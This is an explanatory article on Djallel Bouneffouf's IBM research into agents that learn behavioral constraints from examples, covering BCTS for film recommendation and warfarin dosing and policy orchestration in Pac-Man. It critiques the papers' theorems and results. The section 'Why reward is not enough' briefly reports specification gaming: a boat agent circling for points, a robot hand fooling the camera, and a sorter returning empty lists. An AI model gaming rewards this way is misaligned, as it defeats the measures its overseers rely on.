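# Djallel Bouneffouf's work on teaching AI agents behavioral constraints

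## Who Bouneffouf is and what problem the work addresses

Djallel Bouneffouf is a computer scientist at IBM Research who works on bandit algorithms, methods that learn by trial which of several options yields the most reward. His contribution to AI safety consists mainly of two joint projects from 2018 and 2019. He and colleagues including Francesca Rossi, Nicholas Mattei, Avinash Balakrishnan and Ritesh Noothigattu built agents that learn from examples what they should not do and then pursue reward within those limits. One project produced Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS), an algorithm for recommending films and choosing drug doses. The other produced a controller that switches between a cautious and a reward-seeking way of playing a video game. He has since co-written papers on aligning language models and on superintelligent agents.

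### Career

Bouneffouf completed his doctorate in 2013 at Telecom SudParis, an engineering school in Évry, south of Paris. He formerly worked at Orange Labs, the research arm of the French telephone company, in Lannion, and at the University of British Columbia's Genome Sciences Centre in Vancouver, according to his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Djallel Bouneffouf 0001*. Fordham University's biographical page, *Djallel, Bouneffouf*, says he has spent about a decade at IBM, in Ireland and the United States. CSAuthors' page *Djallel Bouneffouf* lists at least 123 papers between 2011 and 2025, most of them co-written.

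His thesis already dealt with a limit on learning, in the form of a "risk-aware" recommender that adjusts how much it experiments to the user's situation. In *Risk-aware recommender systems*, Bouneffouf, Bouzeghoub and Gancarski (2013) argued that recommending items the user may not want can be dangerous in risky situations, and proposed an algorithm that takes the risk into account. Bouneffouf's *Freshness-Aware Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines this risk as the possibility of disturbing or upsetting the user and scores it from 0 to 1. At 1 the situation counts as critical, and the system may recommend only what it already expects to work. It can experiment when the user is at home or on holiday. While these rules govern when a system may experiment, the later IBM work concerns which options it should avoid, including options that users would rate highly.

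### How a contextual bandit learns

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while paying for every pull. In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives a description of the situation at each step before picking an arm, and it observes the reward of that arm only.

Suppose a service can offer one of three films. Each viewer has a profile of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how much they like comedy and one for how much they like action. The reward is the viewer's rating, also between 0 and 1. The learner keeps two weights for each film and predicts a rating by multiplying each weight by the matching number in the profile and adding the results. If the profile is 0.8 and 0.2 and film A has weights 0.9 and 0.3, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The table below shows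 what the results might be after a few hundred viewers with this profile. The learner has no access to the last column.

| Film | Times shown | Estimated rating | True average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 150 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A learner that always picks the film with the highest estimated rating will keep showing film A and never collect the ratings that would correct its estimate for film C. By its current estimates, offering C to the next 20 such viewers would lower the total rating by 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 points. But if the learner finds from this trial that C is better, showing C to the next 1,000 viewers earns about 120 more points than showing them A. Researchers call trying uncertain options *exploration* and choosing the best-looking option *exploitation*, and every bandit algorithm divides its choices between them.

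Regret measures how well an algorithm does this. It is the difference between the best arm's reward and the chosen arm's reward, added up over all rounds. Always showing film A adds 0.12 to regret per viewer, or 120 after 1,000 viewers, and regret keeps growing at that rate. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper, uses randomness to explore. The learner draws a random guess of each arm's value from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest guess. Film A has 200 ratings, so its draws cluster tightly around 0.78, while film C's draws scatter widely around 0.60. For one viewer, the draws might be 0.77 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.85 for C. The learner then shows film C, and the viewer's rating narrows the range of later draws for C.

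The version for contextual bandits, as Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) set it out in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, works with vectors. Write c for the viewer's profile. For each arm the learner stores an estimated weight vector μ̂ and a matrix B, which starts as the identity matrix and records how much evidence has come in. Each round then has four steps:

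1. For every arm, draw a weight vector μ̃ from a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and covariance v²B⁻¹, where v sets the overall amount of exploration.
2. Choose the arm with the largest predicted reward cᵀμ̃.
3. Observe the reward r of that arm.
4. For that arm, add ccᵀ to B, add r·c to a running total f, and set μ̂ = B⁻¹f.

As B grows, its inverse shrinks and the draws vary less. If every earlier viewer in the example had the same profile, the predicted ratings drawn for film C would spread about 7.6 times as widely as those for film A. This is efficient, but it can be a problem where safety matters, because the learner may try an option precisely because it has little evidence about it, which is harmless if the option is an unfamiliar comedy but could be harmful if it is an unfamiliar dose of a drug.

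### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

In the film example, the film shown to one viewer doesn't affect the next viewer's profile. In general reinforcement learning, an action can affect what comes next. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps ahead count as 8.1 now. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest total discounted reward.

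One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the discounted total reward that follows each action in each state. After every step, the agent adds the reward it received to the discount factor γ times the highest estimate for any action in the new state, then moves the old estimate part of the way toward that sum. With an old estimate of 5, a reward of 1, a highest next estimate of 10 and γ = 0.9, the sum is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 5.5. The agent usually explores by taking a random action with some small probability.

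Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behavior and infers which rewards that person seems to pursue. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. The learner receives an expert's recorded sequences of states and actions. Because the space of possible reward functions is enormous, researchers restrict the search to weighted sums of features they choose, such as a driver's speed and distance from pedestrians. The learner computes how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average, then looks for weights under which the best policy accumulates similar amounts. The 2004 algorithm of Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng returns several candidate weightings, so the designer must also choose among them by inspecting the behavior each one produces.

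### Two surveys of where bandits are in use

According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the original application of bandits was designing medical trials that yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Bandits now have a much wider range of applications, which Bouneffouf has surveyed twice.

*A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) divides the literature into two parts. The first covers nine practical fields: healthcare, finance, pricing, recommender systems, influence in social networks, information retrieval, dialogue systems, anomaly detection and telecommunications. The second covers uses within machine learning, such as choosing an algorithm, tuning its settings or deciding which examples are worth labeling. One healthcare example is dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Physicians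 commonly start patients on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over several weeks, but too low a first dose can lead to a stroke and too high a dose to internal bleeding. A contextual bandit can choose the starting dose (the arm) based on the patient's record (the context).

Bouneffouf and Rish also sorted the applications by type of bandit, with or without context and with fixed or changing rewards, and used the resulting tables to identify gaps. They found no healthcare work that allowed for rewards changing over time, and no work that used context to select features or tune settings. Each method solved one task at a time, so they called for algorithms that transfer knowledge between domains and keep learning without forgetting earlier tasks. A conference version followed in 2020, with Charu Aggarwal as third author.

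The second survey, *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025), covers how bandits can help large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and how those models can help bandits. Bandits can select training data, prompts, responses or evaluation measures for a language model. In prompt selection, for instance, each wording is an arm and the quality of the answer is the reward. Language models can turn raw text into a context for a bandit, or a remark like "that wasn't helpful" into a numerical reward. The survey discusses applications in recommendation, dialogue, autonomous vehicles and robots, healthcare and education.

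Bouneffouf and Feraud identify considerable gaps in the research. They find that studies using language models to aid bandits tend to overlook how much computation is needed, scale and robustness against adversaries, and share too few benchmarks for their methods to be compared. They also call for decisions that people can interpret, theoretical guarantees such as bounds on regret, and methods that work when several agents interact. Their case for combining the two technologies is mostly qualitative. They describe faster training and better responses in general terms, with few measured effects, so the survey is more useful as a guide to the field than as evidence of how much either technology gains. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) has since covered the same topic.

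### Why reward is not enough

All these methods take the reward as given. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2019) describes cases in which that went wrong, drawing on a list of "specification gaming" compiled at DeepMind. A boat-racing agent kept circling to hit the same targets, which raised its score without finishing the race. A robot hand appeared to grasp an object by moving between it and the camera. The paper's 2018 preprint also includes a sorting program that always returned an empty list, which the evaluation metric counted as sorted.

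In those cases the reward measured the wrong thing. Bouneffouf and his colleagues took up a related problem, in which the reward may be perfectly accurate but still not enough to determine what the system should do. Balakrishnan and colleagues give two examples. A child might rate a film highly, but the parents do not want the service to recommend it. A drug might typically work, but a doctor prefers to avoid it because of its effect on the patient's quality of life. They use the term "behavioral constraint" for a restriction on what the agent may do that is separate from its reward.

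Writing a constraint into the reward as a penalty requires someone who can state the constraint. In the setting that Balakrishnan and colleagues consider, the parent or doctor can judge particular cases but may be unable to state a rule, and may not be available later to comment on every recommendation. The agent therefore gets examples of allowed and forbidden choices at the start and no feedback on violations afterwards.

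Earlier bandit research addressed related problems. Some algorithms stay within a known budget, and "conservative" bandits keep total reward above a floor while they experiment. Others start from a record of past choices, but those choices are scored by the same reward the agent will later pursue. Balakrishnan and colleagues found no algorithm for a constraint that is separate from the reward and known only through examples, so they set out to develop one.

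### Ethically bounded AI at IBM

The work belonged to a wider program at IBM. Rossi, the company's global leader for AI ethics, told the computing society ACM (2019) that her role included leading research on value alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values. She and Mattei, who had moved from IBM to Tulane University, proposed the term "ethically bounded AI" for systems that are free to choose how to reach a goal within limits set by ethical principles. Their paper won a Blue Sky award, a prize for ideas, at the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as Wright (2019) reported in *Great Innovative Idea*. Bouneffouf did not co-write the paper, but one of its two worked examples is the constrained bandit he built with Balakrishnan, Mattei and Rossi.

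The two examples represent two ways to set limits on a machine. In the *top-down* approach, people write the rules. Rossi and Mattei illustrate it with CP-nets, which are lists of conditional preferences such as "if the car is a convertible, prefer red". One CP-net holds the user's preferences and another holds the ethical priorities, and the system computes a distance between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the user's preferences. Otherwise, it goes down the user's ranking of the options until it reaches an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold.

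Both of Bouneffouf's projects take the *bottom-up* approach, in which people supply examples and the machine learns the limit from them. For example, a parent setting up an account marks some films as suitable and others as unsuitable, without having to explain what separates them.

Anyone can inspect a written rule before the system runs, but whoever writes it has to foresee the cases, and Rossi and Mattei concede that CP-nets can express only certain kinds of preference. Teaching by example is less work for the teacher, but the system has to generalize to films or patients that the teacher never considered. If a parent marks only violent films as unsuitable, the system learns very little about frightening ones. Rossi and Mattei do not compare the approaches on a common task. They would like designers to be able to combine them, with written rules for the limits and learned preferences for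 the goal, or the reverse, but say it is not yet clear how to weigh a rule against a learned preference.

IBM presented the program as a long-term effort. According to its own account, *Building ethically aligned AI* (2019), a joint team with MIT was gathering data on how people switch between ethical theories, for instance from following duties to weighing consequences, to build similar switching into machines. Rossi and Mattei also asked who should set the boundary, since ethical views differ between cultures and change over time. The parent sets it in the film example and the doctor in the medical one, but Rossi and Mattei left open who should set it for a system used in many countries.

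## Teaching a recommender or dosing system its limits by example

Balakrishnan and colleagues presented Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS) at the 2019 AAAI conference. For each arm, the algorithm keeps separate estimates of the reward and of whether a teacher would allow the choice. The agent learns the constraint before deployment and the reward afterwards.

### The two phases

In the teaching phase, the agent asks the teacher N questions. For each question, it receives a context and picks an arm, and the teacher tells it whether that choice is allowed (1) or not (0). The agent learns the constrained policy from these answers in the same way that ordinary Thompson sampling learns from rewards. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried choosing the arms to ask about by Thompson sampling, which favors arms that seem to be allowed, and at random.

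In the deployment phase the teacher is absent. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the context.
2. For every arm, it draws one set of weights from its beliefs about reward and another from its beliefs about the constraint. Applied to the context, these give a reward score and a constraint score.
3. It chooses the arm with the highest value of σ_online × reward score + (1 − σ_online) × constraint score.
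4. It observes the reward of that arm and updates its reward estimates.

These steps never update the constraint estimates, but the agent keeps drawing from them at random. In ordinary Thompson sampling, if a lucky draw leads the agent to try an arm, the result helps correct the estimate. Here the result doesn't change the constraint estimates, so an arm that the teacher barely covered can keep getting lucky draws for as long as the system runs.

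Balakrishnan and colleagues use the same symbol for the teacher's answer and for a violation, which can mislead anyone implementing the method. A high value must mean "allowed" for the selection rule to work, but their results make sense only if behavioral error counts forbidden choices.

### How reward can outweigh a limit

Suppose the agent is choosing between two films for a child. The horror film has a reward score of 0.9 and a constraint score of 0.1, and the comedy has 0.6 and 0.9. With σ_online at 0.5, the horror film totals 0.50 and the comedy 0.75, so the agent recommends the comedy. At 0.75, the horror film totals 0.70 and the comedy 0.675, so the agent recommends the horror film. The recommendation changes when σ_online is about 0.73.

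If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has learned the constraint perfectly, a forbidden option scores at most σ_online and an allowed one at least 1 − σ_online. When σ_online is below 0.5, a forbidden option therefore can't outscore an allowed one, and any errors must come from inaccurate or noisy scores. Above 0.5, the scoring rule itself permits violations. At 0.75, for example, a forbidden option with a reward of 1 beats every allowed option with a reward below about 0.67.

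IBM's summary *Building ethically aligned AI* says this research models ethical priorities as "deontologic constraints", duties that hold whatever the consequences. That description fits BCTS only at low settings of σ_online. In their review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) distinguish systems that treat ethics as a constraint from systems that add it as one more reward. BCTS is called a constraint method, but its weighted sum works like an extra reward. An agent with a strict limit would first remove the forbidden arms, then maximize reward among the rest. Balakrishnan and colleagues used such an agent, which had access to the true constraints, as a comparison in their experiments.

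### The regret theorems

Balakrishnan and colleagues proved two upper bounds on regret. Both build on a known bound, G(T), for contextual Thompson sampling over T steps. Apart from a logarithmic factor, G(T) grows like T^((1+z)/2), where z is a constant between 0 and 1. With z = 0.5, taking ten times as many steps multiplies this bound by about 5.6, so the bound on average regret per step falls.

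Theorem 1 compares BCTS with a policy that pursues reward alone. In the form that their explanation of it requires, it reads:

R(T) ≤ σ_online · G(T) + (1 − σ_online) · c_max · T · ‖μ* − μᵉ‖

Here μ* stands for the weights that predict reward best, μᵉ for the learned constraint weights and c_max for the length of the longest context vector. The last term grows in proportion to time because the comparison policy ignores the constraint. If obeying the constraint lowers reward by 0.05 points per step, the total loss is 50 points after 1,000 steps and 5,000 after 100,000. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that if the two policies are close, the bound becomes the one for ordinary Thompson sampling. This holds for the formula above, where the last term disappears when μ* and μᵉ are equal.

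The published formula, however, has a plus sign between the two vectors. If both consist of the weights 0.9 and 0.3, their difference has length zero but their sum has length 1.9, and the term keeps growing. The plus sign comes from the proof in the 2018 preprint, where Balakrishnan and colleagues work with the difference until nearly the last line, then replace it with a sum of the largest vector lengths. The result is still an upper bound, since a difference is never longer than the two lengths added together, but it no longer has the property they go on to describe. G(T) also appears to contain a misprint, a factor dγ where the known bound has d². Here d is the number of features and γ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. As printed, demanding 99% certainty instead of 90% would shrink the bound to a fifth, which cannot be right.

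Theorem 2 uses a different benchmark, an ideal agent that also weighs the constraint, with its own weight σ*:

R(T) ≤ max(σ*, σ_online) · G(T) + max(1 − σ*, 1 − σ_online) · G(N)

This bound grows more slowly than T because the benchmark also gives up reward for the constraint. But the proof counts regret about the constraint only over the N teaching steps, although an error that remains after teaching can recur at every step of deployment. The proof also fails when the two weights differ. For example, suppose an agent has perfect estimates and an arm has reward score 1 and constraint score 0. If σ* is 1 and σ_online is 0, the proof's measure of regret is 1 for that step, but the next inequality limits it to 0.

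Neither theorem bounds the number of violations, which is what a parent or doctor would want to know. The only evidence about that number is experimental.

### The film experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 100 most active users and 1,000 most-rated films from MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million ratings, and filled in missing ratings with estimates based on similar users. MovieLens has no parental rules, so they made their own by assigning each user a random age band in line with US census figures and making a grid of the genres each age band may see. A film is forbidden if any of its genres is forbidden. They taught the agent with 200 films that did not appear in deployment, ran deployment for 50,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs.

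In this test the arms are users and the contexts are films, so the agent receives a film and picks a viewer for it, whereas a streaming service picks a film for a given child. This probably makes the constraint easier to obey, since the agent can send a horror film to any of the adults who like horror. Because the users' ages are random, their tastes are also unrelated to what the rules forbid them. At home, the service must choose for a particular child, who may want exactly what the parent has ruled out.

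The table shows the results after 100,000 teaching examples. Regret is the average per step.

| σ_online | Errors, random teaching | Regret, random teaching | Errors, Thompson teaching | Regret, Thompson teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.277 | 489.0 | 0.284 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 0.222 | 542.4 | 0.220 |
| 0.5 | 212.0 | 0.193 | 734.2 | 0.206 |
| 0.75 | 2,416.6 | 0.181 | 2,412.6 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 27,654.2 | 0.181 | 22,900.0 | 0.171 |
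| Agent given the true constraints | 0 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.207 |

With random teaching, the agent at σ_online = 0.75 has the same regret as the agent that ignores the constraint and makes less than a tenth as many errors. At 0.25, it breaks the rules about once in 11,000 steps. These results are good, though slightly weaker than the paper's text suggests. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that at 0.25 the agent made no errors and also beat the agent that knew the constraints, but their table shows 4.6 errors at that setting. The agent made no errors at σ_online = 0, where its regret was clearly worse than that of the agent with full knowledge.

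The claimed advantage of 0.007 in regret at 0.25 is also too small to mean much. The agent with full knowledge needs no teaching, so its regret should be the same however many examples the other agents receive, but in the random-teaching runs it varies by 0.014, from 0.215 to 0.229.

Agents learned the constraint better from random teaching than from Thompson sampling, which surprised Balakrishnan and colleagues. They do not explain the result, but it may be because Thompson sampling mostly repeats allowed choices once it has found some. It therefore asks few questions about many combinations of viewer and genre, and their constraint scores continue to vary widely from draw to draw. In deployment the agent takes the highest of a hundred totals, which favors arms with erratic scores. Random teaching spreads 100,000 questions evenly, about 1,000 per viewer. The two sets of runs are not perfectly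 matched, since even the agents at σ_online = 1, which ignore the teaching, differ by a fifth in their errors. At low values of σ_online, however, random teaching's advantage is a far larger factor than that.

The smaller runs are closer to real use, since a parent is unlikely to answer 1,000 questions about one child. With 5,000 random examples, or about 50 per viewer, the agent at 0.25 made 258.4 errors in 50,000 steps, and with 10,000 examples it made 31.2.

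### The warfarin experiment

In the warfarin test, the agent always gives up reward when it obeys the constraint. It sees 39 facts about a patient, such as age, sex and other drugs taken, and gets a reward for choosing the correct dose from low, medium and high. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two invented features, assigned them to patients at random, and assumed that warfarin would severely reduce the quality of life of anyone with both. The agent should give those patients no dose, a fourth option that earns no reward.

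Agents that ignored the constraint made about 5,100 errors in 20,000 steps, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the patients had both features. The agent with access to the constraint had an average regret of about 0.53, compared with 0.37 for those that ignored it. In their preprint, Balakrishnan and colleagues called the constraints "orthogonal" to the rewards, which suggests that the two are independent. They corrected this in the published version, where they describe the two as overlapping.

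The number of errors at σ_online = 0.25 depended heavily on the method of teaching:

| Teaching examples | Errors, Thompson teaching | Errors, random teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,488.0 | 210.8 |
| 10,000 | 765.4 | 180.0 |
| 50,000 | 2,704.8 | 182.8 |
| 75,000 | 4,752.2 | 164.0 |
| 100,000 | 4,713.6 | 169.8 |

With Thompson teaching, more examples made the agent much worse. At 75,000 examples, it broke the constraint almost as often as an agent that had never learned it. The same teaching gave only 88.2 errors at σ_online = 0, where the agent uses the constrained policy alone, so that policy still ranked "no dose" above the forbidden doses for nearly all the affected patients. The difference in scores must have been too small to preserve that ranking once reward had even a small weight. If a dose has a predicted reward of 0.6 and withholding it has 0, then at σ_online = 0.25 the agent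 chooses the dose whenever its constraint score is less than 0.2 below the score for "no dose".

Balakrishnan and colleagues do not discuss the rise. One possible cause is that Thompson sampling stops proposing a forbidden dose once its score falls below that of "no dose". After that, nearly all new examples of the dose come from patients who are allowed to take it, including those with only one of the two features. A linear score adds up the effects of separate features, so it cannot exactly express a rule that applies only when both are present. The new examples would therefore raise the dose's score for the forbidden patients too, until it nearly equals the score for "no dose". Random teaching keeps supplying forbidden cases, which would explain why its errors stay between 164 and 211.

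The discrepancy between text and table is larger here than in the film test. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that after 50,000 examples the agent at 0.25 made only 1,500 mistakes, against nearly 20,000 for all the other agents. The table for Thompson teaching lists 2,704.8 mistakes for that agent, and no agent in either warfarin table made more than 5,142. The 1,500 may come from the row for 5,000 examples, which lists 1,488.0. The tables also contain a better result than the one they describe. With 50,000 random examples, the agent at 0.25 made 182.8 mistakes and had about the same regret as the agent with full knowledge. If a quarter of the patients had both features, the agent at 0.25 gave warfarin to about 4% of those who should not have had it.

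At 0.5 the method failed with either kind of teaching, making between 3,818 and 4,943 errors. Accurate constraint scores would have prevented violations at that setting, so the learned scores must have been very inaccurate.

### The slider for parents and "ethical priorities"

The team had already shown the film system at a conference in Stockholm in July 2018. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an interface that lets the user adjust σ_online and add examples to refine the constraint. For each film, the system highlights the features that counted most toward the reward and those that counted most toward the constraint. A parent could see, for instance, that a film scored well on the reward because it was an adventure but badly on the constraint because it was a thriller.

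According to VentureBeat, σ_online was a slider that let parents balance the ethical principles against the child's preferences. The slider is easy to use, but its scale is misleading. In the film experiment with random teaching, raising σ_online from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplied the errors by 46, and raising it to 0.75 multiplied them by another 11.

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues published a longer account, *Using multi-armed bandits to learn ethical priorities for online AI systems* (2019), in the IBM Journal of Research and Development. It changed the wording from constraints to priorities. Vishwanath and colleagues describe a system that, as in the earlier film work, excludes certain films from the results for underage users. They class the article among the studies in which the designer, developer or researcher decides what is ethical. They do not mention a new algorithm, so the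 clearest addition is the broader idea of a priority.

Francesca Rossi, who had explained that idea to VentureBeat in 2018, said the team had also experimented with examples that were "not just yes/no constraints" but "things like priorities", which let the teacher be more articulate. The magazine gives no results for these experiments. BCTS could in principle accept such examples unchanged, because its definition of the teacher's answer allows any number from 0 to 1. A parent might give a cartoon 1, a mild thriller 0.4 and a horror film 0. At σ_online = 0.5, the thriller would beat the cartoon if its reward score were more than 0.6 higher, while the horror film could not beat the cartoon. A score like the thriller's may suit a parent who wants to set a priority, but it would be a poor way to prohibit a film.

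### What a designer should check

The most important test is to count violations on new cases at the exact σ_online setting the system will use. The warfarin results show that good behavior at 0 does not guarantee good behavior at other settings. The designer should repeat the test after any further teaching, because the same setting can then produce very different behavior. The designer should also count needless refusals. Behavioral error leaves them out, so a system that withheld warfarin from everyone would have a perfect score.

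Every arm needs examples of forbidden choices as well as allowed ones, and asking the teacher random questions is a simple way to get them. Such questions are safe even in medicine if the teacher only judges proposed doses and no patient receives them. BCTS learns separate constraint weights for each arm, so new arms need teaching too. The film experiment used the same viewers in both phases, so it gives no evidence about a viewer who joins later. In a service whose arms are films, every new release would need its own examples.

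If some violations are unacceptable however high the reward, the designer should not rely on the weighted sum. The designer could instead exclude every arm whose constraint score falls below a threshold and let the agent maximize reward among the rest. This would not fix mistakes in the learned scores, but it would stop a high reward from overriding a correct score.

Someone also has to control the slider. A parent can set limits for a child, or a doctor for a patient, but on most online services the person who would set the limit is also the one who would be tempted to lift it. Mattei told VentureBeat that with such personal limits, "if you can express them, you can also override them." The magazine suggested letting a friend or relative control the slider.

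Finally, the system needs feedback about the constraint after launch. Balakrishnan and colleagues planned a version in which the agent could ask the teacher questions during deployment. Without that ability, a designer would have to regularly sample the system's decisions and ask the parent or doctor to judge them.

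## Switching between a cautious and a reward-seeking policy

BCTS treats each choice separately, but in a game or on the road, a move that looks harmless can lead to a violation several steps later. Ritesh Noothigattu of Carnegie Mellon University, Bouneffouf and seven others at IBM designed policy orchestration for such tasks. The agent learns one policy that satisfies a constraint and another that pursues reward. At each step, a contextual bandit called the orchestrator selects which policy to use.

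Noothigattu and colleagues released the full paper in 2018. A shorter conference version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), reports the same method and results.

### Learning the two policies

Training has five steps:

1. People demonstrate the task while respecting the constraint.
2. The agent infers a reward function, the constraint reward, from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.
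3. The agent trains on the constraint reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces the constrained policy.
4. It trains separately on the task's own reward, which produces the reward policy.
5. The orchestrator practices on the task and learns which policy to use in which situation.

Noothigattu and colleagues give three reasons for not having the agent follow the constrained policy all the time, even though that might seem safer. People who are good at showing what to avoid may be poor at earning reward. Parts of the task may have no demonstrations because they are dangerous, hard to model or too dull to record, so the agent has to learn for itself what works there. The researchers also hope that the agent will find a better mix of caution and reward-seeking than any demonstrator did.

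### What the orchestrator learns from

The orchestrator uses Thompson sampling, with the two policies as its arms. After each step it receives this reward for the policy it picked:

r = λ · [r_C + γ · V_C(s′)] + (1 − λ) · [r_R + γ · V_R(s′)]

Here r_C is the constraint reward for the step, r_R is the task reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. V_C(s′) is the expected constraint reward from s′ onward under the constrained policy, and V_R(s′) is the expected task reward from s′ onward under the reward policy. The user sets λ. At 0 the orchestrator always plays the reward policy, and at 1 it always plays the constrained policy. This is the reverse of σ_online in BCTS, where 1 means ignoring the constraint.

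An ordinary bandit uses only the immediate reward, so the formula also includes the value of the next state. Suppose a car is speeding along an empty road toward a school crossing. It has not yet endangered anyone, so r_C may be normal, but V_C(s′) will be low if the car can no longer stop in time.

V_R is the value of letting the reward policy choose every action from then on, and V_C is the value of letting the constrained policy do so, but the orchestrator keeps switching between them. V_R therefore still counts a forbidden bonus among the points to come, even if the orchestrator has learned to turn it down. Noothigattu and colleagues prove no regret bound for this modified bandit, so the case for it rests on their experiment.

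### Why they combine policies

The designer could combine the goals at either of two earlier points. One option is to add the constraint reward to the task reward and train a single policy on the sum. Another is to generate demonstrations with the reward policy, pool them with the constrained ones, and run inverse reinforcement learning on the mixture. Either option could use a weight like λ.

Noothigattu and colleagues combine the policies rather than the rewards so that an observer can see which policy is acting at any moment. This isn't possible with a single policy trained on a summed reward, because each action reflects both goals. They contrast their design with a selector by Laroche and Feraud, which picked one policy for a whole episode regardless of the situation.

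The design that provides this visibility also limits the orchestrator to actions that one of its two policies recommends. If the reward policy would chase a ghost and the constrained policy would retreat down an empty corridor, the agent cannot take a third route that avoids the ghost and still collects points. A policy trained on the summed reward could learn that route. Noothigattu and colleagues did not test the alternatives, so their paper does not show how much performance the agent loses in exchange for the visibility.

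### The Pac-Man test

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating dots while avoiding ghosts. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, but loses 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught by a ghost, which ends the game. Two capsules make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. Noothigattu and colleagues chose "do not eat ghosts" as the constraint, so the agent has to give up points to obey it.

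The researchers produced the 100 demonstrations without human players. They trained a policy on the game's reward with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in a real application, where the exact constraint is unknown. Human mistakes are also harder to handle than random moves, because people can share a bad habit or disagree about the rule. Noothigattu and colleagues list noisy demonstrations and disagreement between demonstrators as subjects for later research.

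The researchers also made the constraint easy to find. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had to fit weights to only four features: dots eaten, winning, ghosts eaten and losing. One of these, ghosts eaten, directly measures violations of the constraint. In a real task, a designer who does not know the constraint might leave out the feature it depends on.

Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best score of 2,144 out of a possible 2,170. The constrained policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370, so an orchestrator that respects the constraint can beat the constrained policy by only about 100 points, or 8%. The synthetic demonstrator already played well, so the test doesn't cover careful but unskilled demonstrators, the case where orchestration should help most.

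Noothigattu and colleagues then trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of a range of λ values and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when λ was above 0.22.

At moderate settings above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to play the reward policy until Pac-Man eats a capsule, switch to the constrained policy while any ghost is scared, and switch back when the effect wears off. The constrained policy is unnecessary at other times because Pac-Man can eat only scared ghosts.

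The orchestrator discovered only part of this routine on its own. Its context consisted of a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost. With a linear score for each policy, the only rule it could learn was to use one policy below some distance and the other policy above it. Noothigattu and colleagues say they restricted the context to demonstrate this behavior. The orchestrator did learn which policy to use on each side, but the designers had already chosen distance as the basis for switching.

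### Why the behavior flips

Noothigattu and colleagues do not explain why the threshold lies where it does, but a calculation from their published weights comes close. They rescaled the learned weights so that the absolute values would add up to about 1,210, the total for the game's own weights. The last column below is based on weights rescaled to exactly that total.

| Event | Game reward | Learned weight × 1,000 | Constraint reward, rescaled |
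|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.84 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 55.07 | 52.8 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −970.59 | −930.0 |
| Losing | −500 | −234.34 | −224.5 |

Eating a ghost reduces the constraint reward by 930 and adds 200 to the game reward. Considering immediate reward alone, the two balance when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), which gives λ ≈ 0.18. At λ = 0.1, eating the ghost is worth 180 − 93 = 87 to the orchestrator, and at λ = 0.4 it is worth 120 − 372 = −252.

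The balance would fall between 0.215 and 0.22 only if a ghost were worth about 255 to 262 points in the game instead of 200. Future value may explain the difference. When the reward policy moves toward a scared ghost, V_R rises at once because a bonus is near, but V_C may hardly change because the constrained policy could still turn away. The coarse context may also contribute, since the orchestrator must give the same score to every situation with the same distance to a scared ghost.

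The change is abrupt because eating any ghost earns the same bonus and incurs the same penalty, so if one is worth eating, they all are. If the bonuses ranged from 50 to 800 points, the break-even values of λ would range from about 0.05 to 0.46, and raising λ would rule out the violations a few at a time.

### The weight has to be set by hand

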